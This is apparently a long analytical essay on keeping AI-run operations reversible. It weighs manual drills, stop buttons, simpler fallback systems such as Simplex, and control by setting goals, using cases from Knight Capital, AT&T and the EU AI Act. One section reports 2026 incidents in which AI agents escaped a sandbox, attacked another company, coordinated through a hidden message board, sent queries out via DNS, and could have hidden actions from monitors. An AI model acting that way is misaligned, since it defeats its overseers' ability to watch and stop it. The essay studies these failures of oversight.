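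The 53-day estimate assumes that the agency trusts its restored system at once, but checking the system first would add a further delay. Yu recommends checking a restored AI's outputs before relying on it, since the same input can give different results. Thiemann says that after an attack that corrupts a system's data, a company has to show that it has restored the right version, because the latest backup may contain the corruption. Each week of checking would add 6.2 million claims to the agency's backlog and about 12 days to the time needed to clear it.

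### Proving it for 72 hours

A proposal from May 2026 would have institutions prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. Its main example is a petrochemical plant, but it is also meant for hospitals, power companies and other institutions. Each institution would first agree how much error it could accept with the AI off. It would then measure how long people took to gain safe control, how many mistakes they made, and what share of the staff had ever done such a drill.

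Under the plan, certain warning signs, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable control, would oblige operators to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. The operator at the console would have the authority to do this without waiting for the AI team. A plant might aim to have a unit stable within 30 minutes. When the AI was brought back, it would at first only make recommendations while people kept running the unit, so that managers could see whether staff could still correctly disagree with it.

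The proposal describes an invented drill on a distillation column that has had an AI optimiser for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer, and one junior operator realises that he has only seen it run without the optimiser in training slides. Because the drill is invented, it isn't evidence of how real plants would perform, but it illustrates problems that a real drill could reveal and a written plan could not.

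Such a test would be much better than a plan that nobody has tried. The test would also suit the petrochemical plant better than the claims agency. In the plants the proposal describes, AI runs on top of ordinary control systems, so operators still have their screens, alarms and emergency stops when the AI is off. An office that has rebuilt its work around an AI may have no older system to fall back on.

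The length of the test also matters. Three days is long enough to find out whether people can take over and whether the night shift knows what to do, but FEMA requires 30. At the claims agency, a three-day outage leaves 2.7 million unpaid claims, which the restored system clears in five days. Few clinics would run out of money, and the staff could get through it on overtime. The agency might pass a three-day test easily and still be unable to cope with a month-long outage.

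Passing a drill also means little unless the institution has said what it must keep running. Hardly any large automated operation could maintain full output by hand, but an institution that chooses its own core can pick one small enough to guarantee a pass. The claims agency could deal with this by publishing its list of urgent cases before the drill and letting clinics and patients object to omissions. It could then run the core by hand for three days and use the results, including the number of telephone calls, to work out on which day of a longer outage the staff would fall behind.

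## The view that being able to stop is enough

An agency that cannot run even its core operations by hand can still turn its AI off, and some people think that is enough. They call automation "reversible" if people can stop the system, whether or not people can take over its work. They would put money into making sure the system can be stopped, rather than into manual fallback.

Growth and the passage of time do little to weaken a person's ability to stop an AI system, which supports the view that this ability is enough. One manager can cut off a system whether it decides a thousand claims a day or a million, and a manager who last pressed a stop button five years ago can still press it.

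A stop is also easy to test. The claims agency could cut the system off for ten minutes on a quiet Sunday, check that no payment went out, and do the same the next month, whereas a convincing drill of manual processing would take weeks. And people need to understand less to stop a system than to take it over. They need good reason to think something is wrong, but they don't need to know what the system was about to do next.

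### Trains and aircraft

Air pressure holds a train's brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes go on. Engineers call this fail-safe design, and it works because a stationary train is usually safe. An airliner's designers can't rely on stopping, so they use what engineers call fail-operational design. They install several flight computers, and if one fails, the others carry on.

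The argument for stopping is persuasive for operations that resemble the train, but much less so for those that resemble the aircraft. The claims agency resembles the train for about a month, until the unpaid bills start to do damage. Some systems switch from one kind to the other depending on where they are. In November 2000, a fire on a funicular train at Kaprun in Austria caused a loss of hydraulic pressure, which stopped the train automatically, as its designers intended, but inside a tunnel. The fire killed 155 people.

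Robots have the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI that controls physical machines, concludes that no response is safe in every situation. A robot that halts at once may fall over if it is balancing, or drop what it is carrying. The survey suggests that it may instead need a "minimum-risk transition" suited to the task, such as putting down its load before stopping.

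Designers of automated vehicles have a similar idea, the minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At the higher levels of automation, the vehicle must reach that condition without a driver's help. Pulling onto the hard shoulder usually qualifies, but stopping in the fast lane might be more dangerous than continuing to drive.

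But pulling over can be wrong too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled its software so that the cars would stay where they were after a crash of that kind. The taxi had an automatic safety procedure, but its designers had not matched it to the situation.

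### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes close to writing this view into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to ignore or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

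Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to do the system's work. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one way a provider may make a system robust. An agency could therefore comply fully with Article 14 and have no manual fallback.

The Act counts systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, including healthcare, as high-risk, so a European version of the claims agency would have to comply. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

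The Act does not define a safe state. That matters little for benefit claims, but the high-risk list also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The provider of an AI that helps balance an electricity grid will have to work out how to halt it safely, presumably without causing a blackout.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A stop protects people only if somebody uses it in time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out what happened that morning in a 2013 order.

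Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. On that server, a setting meant for the new software switched on old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The old code sent out orders to fill a customer's request, but it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. It generated about four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

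Knight's staff had the authority and the means to stop the software. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, they tried to find the fault while the software kept running. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old code there as well.

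An automatic limit would have worked better than relying on people. Knight had set a $2 million ceiling on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any automatic control. By the end the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. At that average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about one second, which is too fast for a person to stop the software, but a simple check on each order could have stopped it in time.

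Exchanges now have their own automatic halts. If the price of a US share stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, trading in all shares normally pauses for 15 minutes. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. But these halts respond to prices, and the index hardly moved while Knight was losing money. They protect the market from a panic better than they protect a firm from its own software, so a firm also needs a limit on its own orders.

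Automatic halts can misfire. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it closed the market early on two days. Regulators thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

Knight was also still at risk after it stopped its trading software. It held billions of dollars of shares that could lose more value before it sold them, and it needed a $400 million rescue within days.

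### Landing 4,500 aircraft

People can stop an enormous system in the right circumstances. On the morning of 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the air traffic command centre, ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, and nobody had given such an order before. According to the *9/11 Commission Report* (2004), about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. By shortly after noon, about two and a half hours after the order, the sky was clear of commercial and private flights.

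The grounding of US flights in September 2001 is the best evidence that scale alone does not prevent people from stopping a system. It also shows that people will tolerate a lot of disruption when the reason is plain. Airlines did not resume flights until 13 September, and only a few left that day. Congress soon gave the industry $5 billion in compensation, partly for losses caused by the grounding.

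But carrying out the order took thousands of controllers and pilots, who had to find runways for all those aircraft and bring them down safely. They could do it because they landed aircraft every day. In this case, the country's ability to stop flights depended on its ability to run them. If AI had been flying the planes and directing the traffic, with nobody left who could do either, Sliney would have depended on the AI to carry out his order. That would be acceptable after a terrorist attack, but less so if he had given the order because nobody trusted the AI.

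An operation of this kind therefore needs a trained crew or a separate, simpler system that can be trusted to bring it to rest. The claim that stopping takes few staff holds for operations like trains, which are safe almost as soon as they stop.

### OpenAI stops its own work

In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, twice stopped part of its own AI development. These are rare public examples of an AI developer halting its own work, although most of the details come from OpenAI itself.

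The first pause followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely restart, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also suspended reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August, but it had begun in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

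Some work stayed paused for longer. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and kept some smaller experiments on hold even after that, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing its next model, Astra, for release.

OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost in dollars. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the only dollar figure, an estimate by outside experts that the computing used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not cover the pause.

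A company that stops alone may also fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging on safety, which could put them on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. Anthropic had concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. It had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

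Hardly anybody outside OpenAI depended on the work it stopped. Forlini reports that work on customer products continued throughout the first pause, along with other research. The pause shows that a company will accept delay and expense to stop its own research. But it delayed things that people did not yet have, so it gives little evidence of whether the company would switch off a model that hospitals or banks were using.

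The second pause was a harder test of the off switch. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that turns web names into numerical addresses. It sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. A human reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

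A month earlier, OpenAI had described a sensible rule. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity, so nobody had to prove danger before stopping it. In September the manual stop took more than four times as long as the rule allowed. Staff at Knight overlooked the warnings, but at OpenAI somebody saw the warning almost at once and the stop failed. Defenders of this view are right that people can test a stop easily, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they need to do it often.

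The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

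Stopping AI agents also depends on somebody noticing that they need to be stopped. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board. OpenAI could have stopped them at any point, but its staff did not know about the board. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

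### Authority without an alternative

The main objection to this view is that an organisation may have a working stop button but be unable to function without the service. As the operation grows, the organisation may become less willing to press the button, even though it still works.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose managers at the claims agency suspect that the system has started to pay claims it should refuse. If they are right, each day of delay costs D. If they stop the system, each day without it costs clinics and patients C. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the fault is real is greater than

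p* = C / D

Say the fault would waste A$20 million a day and an outage would cost A$2 million a day, because clinics are used to waiting for their money. The managers should stop the system if they think there is more than a 10% chance of a fault. A few years later, clinics have come to rely on payment within a day, and an outage costs A$10 million. Now the managers should wait until they are more than 50% sure. The system, the button and the managers' authority are all the same as before, but the managers need five times as much confidence to use them. (The figures are invented. The ratio would also rise if the agency could recover some of the wrongful payments, because D would be smaller.)

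The managers in this example are behaving reasonably, and better training in using the stop would not change their answer. Article 14 would not change it either, since it gives them a power they already have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegation alone does not disempower people. It lists replacement options, as well as the right to decide, among the things that could protect them, and a stop does not provide a replacement.

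Defenders can answer part of this by making the decision in advance. Exchanges chose the 7% threshold on a calm day, so nobody has to weigh the cost of a halt while prices are collapsing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule had the same purpose. But an organisation that depends heavily on a system will also feel the cost of stopping when it writes the rule, and may set the threshold so high that the rule never applies. (Whether anybody would believe a threat to stop such a system is a further question, which belongs to the debate over dependence.)

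False alarms make this worse. OpenAI warns that the safeguards on Astra may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent has been running for a long time. Some users can review the action and continue, but when software connects to the model directly, the task stops. A business can tolerate an interruption to a draft report, but if its payroll is interrupted, it will soon ask for less sensitive safeguards.

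### What banks have to plan for

Bank regulators have faced this objection before. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments had the legal power to let big banks fail but mostly did not dare to, because too many people depended on them. Regulators responded by requiring the largest banks to plan how to close, rather than requiring every bank to prove that it could carry on through any disaster.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the biggest US banks must file resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The plans include which businesses the bank would sell, how it would pay for the process, and how payments would keep flowing in the meantime. In 2016 regulators found the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, not credible or inadequate for an orderly bankruptcy. A bank that fails to fix such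 a plan can face limits on its growth. Britain has since extended the idea to smaller banks. Since October 2025 they have had to prepare for a "solvent exit", which means repaying or transferring all their deposits while they still have the money to do so.

This is the view's best reply. It means that a bare stop is not enough and the ending must be orderly, but this is still a much smaller demand than manual operation. A company whose service depends on an AI model would have to say how much notice customers would get, where their records would go, who could serve them next, and what money it had set aside for this. It would not need to keep a reserve of clerks who could do the model's work indefinitely.

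The comparison is imperfect because a failing bank usually keeps its computers and most of its staff while it winds down, and regulators expect its critical operations, such as payments, to continue until somebody else can take them over. A company that has switched off its AI because it no longer trusts it has lost the system it would use to close in an orderly way. It would have to wind down by hand or with another system, so its plan needs some operational capability, if only for a few months.

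Even a complete plan may go unused. By March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse, one of the country's two biggest banks. When the bank began to collapse, they instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with state support. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

A wind-down works best when customers can go elsewhere, as most bank depositors and users of a chatbot or food delivery app can. Switzerland also had another large bank, UBS, to take over Credit Suisse. Someone whose claim a public health insurer hasn't paid has no other insurer to send it to, so a wind-down plan for the claims agency would have to name another body that could decide a million claims a day.

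## The view that the fallback should be simpler automation

If an AI that decides a million claims a day fails, probably only another machine could keep up. People who hold this view would keep an older, narrower or simpler system ready, with staff who understand it in charge. An ordinary server can apply fixed rules to a million claims overnight, and can still do so after sitting idle for three years. It can also respond in milliseconds, so it suits work that is too fast for people. Some claims would be decided worse than under the AI, but the realistic alternative is often to leave those claims undecided.

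### Using simplicity to control complexity

Control engineers have developed this idea furthest. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha 2001), the paper that gave the approach its name, the computer scientist Lui Sha questioned the common belief that building software in diverse ways makes it robust, and proposed relying on simplicity instead. In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can prove safe does the work while a simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis written under Sha, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

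*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one they cannot prove correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list, without adding, removing or changing any item, and then check that the result is in order. If it is out of order, or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list.

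This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. But a simple program, like a person, can be too slow for the scale of the work. Bubble sort, the simple program here, needs roughly 25,000 times as many comparisons as a fast method to sort a million items, so a one-second job could take seven hours. Sha's remedy is to find a faster program that engineers can still verify.

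A moving machine needs a different check, because there is usually no single correct command to compare with. The decision module instead works out where a command would lead. Take a driverless truck travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, with a simple controller that can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

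A truck 39 metres from the obstacle has not hit anything, but the simple controller can no longer prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this distinction precisely. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on.

The module has to switch while the truck can still stop in time, so it needs a margin. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the truck could travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres a second, and it would then need 40.8 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch once the gap falls below about 43 metres. If a person had to take control instead and needed five seconds to do so, the truck would need another 100 metres.

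*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists several ways to calculate the margin. Engineers can shrink the recoverable region by the most the system could change in one step, as here. They can also simulate the next step, or compute every state the system could reach in it. Each method requires knowing the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this requirement as the constraint on safe switching.

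Simplex works with neural networks, at least in the laboratory. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested it on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the neural controller. For the rover, they could not easily write equations covering every danger, so they set limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. They also note that the simple controller in such designs often just halts the machine, in which case Simplex provides a way to shut down but does not keep the service running.

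### What the claims agency would need

The claims agency could pair its AI with an old rules engine, but it would have to decide what counts as recoverable, perhaps by setting a limit on the money lost. Suppose the average claim is worth A$100, so the agency pays out A$100 million a day, or about A$70,000 a minute, and it could absorb A$10 million in wrong payments. A monitor would add up the AI's payments that the old rules would have refused. If it checks once a minute, it should hand over to the rules when the total comes within A$70,000 of the A$10 million limit. Staff would have to keep removing legitimate payments from the total, because a good AI will sometimes be right where the rules are wrong.

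But the monitor has a problem that Sha's sorting program doesn't, because it can only catch errors that its rules can detect. A duplicate bill is easy to spot, but checking whether the patient really saw the doctor is as hard as deciding it in the first place. An AI that got this wrong could go on paying for months without coming near the limit.

Shelby suggests keeping a payment-screening rules engine in reserve. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for supply chains run by AI, with classical ordering rules as the fallback. One such rule uses two numbers, s and S. When stock falls to s or below, the shop orders enough to bring it back up to S. If s is 20 and S is 100, a shop with 15 items left orders 85. The rule is simple enough for a clerk to follow by hand, and a computer can apply it to every item in every shop. Dai and colleagues want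 the fallback to be "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". Persistent warning signs would trigger the simple rules, and if the danger continued, the system would need a person's permission before committing to anything.

An earlier version of the same AI model is a less obvious candidate. It is easy to install and has a track record, but people may understand it no better than its successor. A firm that rents its model can return to the old version only while the supplier keeps it running. Software that once worked can also be unsafe to restore. When Knight Capital's staff removed new code from seven servers in 2012, they activated the faulty old code there.

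Boeing took more care with the 777, which according to Sha has two controllers. The normal one was written for the 777 and is capable of finely tuned flight in many conditions, while the secondary one is based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range that the secondary one can keep stable, so that the secondary one can take over.

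Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners can drop from "normal law" to simpler modes, first "alternate law" and then "direct law", in which the crew lose automatic protections, including some against stalling. Falling back to simpler automation may therefore give people more to do when something has already gone wrong.

### AT&T, January 1990

The most detailed record of a large automated service failing and recovering in this way concerns AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States. In 1990 the network handled more than 115 million calls a day through 114 computerised switches, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper that drew on press accounts. The company's own technical report (AT&T, 1990) describes the failure and the repair.

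At about 2.30 pm on 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and, as was routine, stopped taking new calls for a few seconds while it reset itself. Other switches recorded that it was out of service, and when it started sending calls again they began to update their records. A software flaw left the processor making the update in each switch vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged the processor's data and it shut down to restart.

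Each switch had a duplicate processor, which took over as planned. But the duplicate had the same flaw, and a second pair of calls disabled it too. The failure then spread from switch to switch because they all ran the same program. AT&T had introduced the flaw in mid-December, in an update meant to help switches reach a backup signalling network faster.

Sims (1990), in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, reported the next day that about half the calls dialled on the network failed. Burke puts the number of failed calls above 50 million in nine hours. That would mean about 100 million attempts on what AT&T describes as a quieter Monday than usual, so the figure presumably includes many redials.

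AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which failed. They had to infer the cause from error messages and the behaviour of individual switches. They stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the failing processors. The last link was clear at 11.30 pm. Burke adds that traffic had by then fallen low enough for the network to settle. On Tuesday the engineers replaced the December update with the previous program. Then they reproduced the fault in a laboratory, corrected it and restored the backup links.

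This supports the case for simpler automation up to a point. AT&T returned to an older program rather than manual exchanges, and the program worked. But it was only about a month out of date, and a lighter load had already ended the failure before engineers reinstalled it. The rollback kept the failure from happening again while they looked for the flaw. The automatic fallback had failed within seconds, and recovery depended on people who understood the network well enough to diagnose a fault they had never seen.

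### When the fallback fails too

AT&T's duplicate processor could have taken over if a circuit board had broken, but it was useless against a software flaw because it ran the same software. A simpler fallback avoids that problem, but it may still rely on the same power supply, network or bad data as the AI.

A small amount of sharing matters a great deal. Suppose the AI fails on 1% of days and so does its fallback. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in 10,000. Now suppose one in ten of the AI's failures has a cause that also disables the fallback. The chance that both fail on a given day becomes

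0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

or about one day in 900. Making the fallback ten times as reliable on its own account only improves this to one day in 990. The agency would do better to find out what the two systems have in common.

Simplex itself has this weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the simple controller or the decision module, nothing protects the machine. Nesti and colleagues address this by running the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, although both share one chip.

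Shared mistakes are harder to remove than shared equipment. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

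Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times.

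Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. The universities made no obvious difference, since programs from both shared the same faults. For example, some students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true on a computer with limited precision.

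*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used five coding tools, three programming languages and 23 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI coding agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
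| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Many of the AI programs made the same geometrical mistake. When asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them.

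Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, average failures fell from 387 per million tests to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several made together. Knight and Leveson, whose result covered one small problem, concluded that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but they did not claim that the method was useless.

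Both experiments are more relevant to backing up one AI model with another than to backing it up with old rules, because the programs they tested all attempted the same job to the same standard. Sha wants a fallback that attempts less, so that engineers can verify it. But even a verified program can contain a mistake from its specification. If the agency's policy manual lists the wrong dose for a drug, the AI and the rules may both approve that dose.

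### 3 September 2026

Switching between AI suppliers would have been an unreliable fallback on the morning of 3 September 2026, when three of them had problems at the same time. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors on several of its most capable models at 6.23 am Pacific time, and OpenAI and xAI reported problems within the next hour and a half. OpenAI and Anthropic marked theirs as fixed at about 9.15 am, and xAI did so at 10.05 am.

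The causes are only partly known. SpaceX said an outage at its computing centre in Memphis had disrupted xAI's chatbot, Grok, and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, so a shared failure there could plausibly explain two of the three outages. But Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and ITPro cites no statement from Anthropic about the cause. OpenAI told Wired that it had a routing error that started at about 7.43 am. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages.

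Some people online guessed that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT that day and overloaded it. Nobody has confirmed this, but a fallback that works when one customer switches may fail when all of them switch at once. For example, if three suppliers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two would each need to run at 105% of capacity to serve everybody.

A rules engine on the claims agency's own servers would have kept running through all of this. It shares less with the AI than any other machine the agency might keep in reserve.

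### When the world has moved on

The old rules may still run correctly but no longer suit the claims. Once an AI can read a doctor's letter, clinics may stop filling in the coded forms that the rules require. The rules also don't cover treatments introduced after they were written. Fraudsters who hear that the agency has gone back to its 2026 rules will know what those rules miss.

The agency can calculate how much of this it can tolerate. If its 2,000 trained staff can decide 120,000 claims a day by hand, the rules must handle at least the other 88%. If the rules could handle 97% when the AI replaced them and lose three percentage points a year, they reach 88% after three years. A year later, 150,000 claims a day need a person, and the agency has a scale gap again even though its rules engine and staff have not changed.

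Boeing's approach suggests preventing this by restricting the newer system so that the older one can always take over. The agency could refuse any claim that lacks the coded fields, even if the AI does not need them. It could also run the rules on every claim alongside the AI and publish the share of claims the rules can handle. Some staff would have to keep updating the rules, and they would be the ones who still understood them.

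Every day the restriction is in place, clinics have to fill in forms that the AI does not use, and the agency gives up some of the benefit it bought the AI for. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI fails. Managers who have not seen a failure for five years will be tempted to drop the forms, and nothing will appear to go wrong when they do.

### Whether a machine counts

If a rules engine decides 880,000 claims and clerks decide the rest, only 12% of the work has gone back to people. Critics can fairly say that this view replaces the question of handing operations back to people with a different one.

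Engineers in this field would probably agree, because they were never trying to give the work to people. In some of their designs, the simple machine guards against a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller under supervision could be a human pilot. Sha's examples include a pump that lets a hospital patient press a button for more morphine and has to stay safe whatever the patient does.

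How much this matters depends on why someone wanted reversion. A patient waiting for a refund needs a correct payment and has no reason to care whether a clerk or a rules engine approved it. An agency that has stopped trusting its AI mainly needs a substitute that staff can check and that does not depend on the AI. Fixed rules meet that need far better than another model would. But someone who wants people to remain able to do the work gets very little from a rules engine, which may even lead managers to let the clerks go.

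People may also understand the simpler automation less well than this view assumes. Each of US Medicare's 4.5 million screening rules may be easy to read, but a clerk could not predict how the whole set would handle an unusual claim without running the rules. Staff could more plausibly be said to be in charge of a few hundred rules that they could explain to a claimant, although a smaller set would send more claims to clerks.

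## The view that people keep control by setting goals

Ministers, generals and company boards direct operations they could not carry out themselves. A health minister usually can't read an X-ray, but nobody concludes that the minister has lost control of the hospitals. People who hold this view think the same applies to AI. As long as people decide what an operation is for and can see that it achieves this, they control it, even if none of them could do the work.

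If this view is right, much of the worry about reversion is misplaced. A minister could never decide a million benefit claims a day herself. When an AI replaces the clerks at the claims agency, she depends on a machine instead of on thousands of people. The clerks lose something, but they never set the rules for who gets benefits.

### A standard from the debate on weapons

The best-known account of this kind of control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. The campaign group Article 36 and others proposed keeping such weapons under "meaningful human control", so that people, not computers, would control decisions about lethal force and be morally responsible for them. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) explains that the aim is to avoid responsibility gaps, in which a system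 does something and no moral agent is responsible for it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular before anyone had worked out what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the theory. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They draw on the work of Fischer and Ravizza, philosophers of free will, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to machines.

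They call the first one tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be true that the system would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different, so a good record does not prove tracking. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, until researchers found that it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A claims AI could go wrong in the same way if most past fraud came from a few postcodes and it learned to refuse claims from there.

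The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that any blame will fall on the commanders, while the commanders accept the blame but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

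Neither condition requires anyone to be able to do the system's work or to be nearby when it acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that the existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that particular place, how closely people should supervise it, whether they could turn it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Control by setting goals therefore requires people to know more about the machine before it starts, though they need less skill at the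 work itself.

Their standard also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the result she wanted, still has meaningful human control of it in their account, though she is guilty of a war crime. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a rival argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not merely the reasons they do act on. The 2018 version seems more useful for thinking about reversion because it distinguishes a minister who has lost control of her agency from one who is using it badly.

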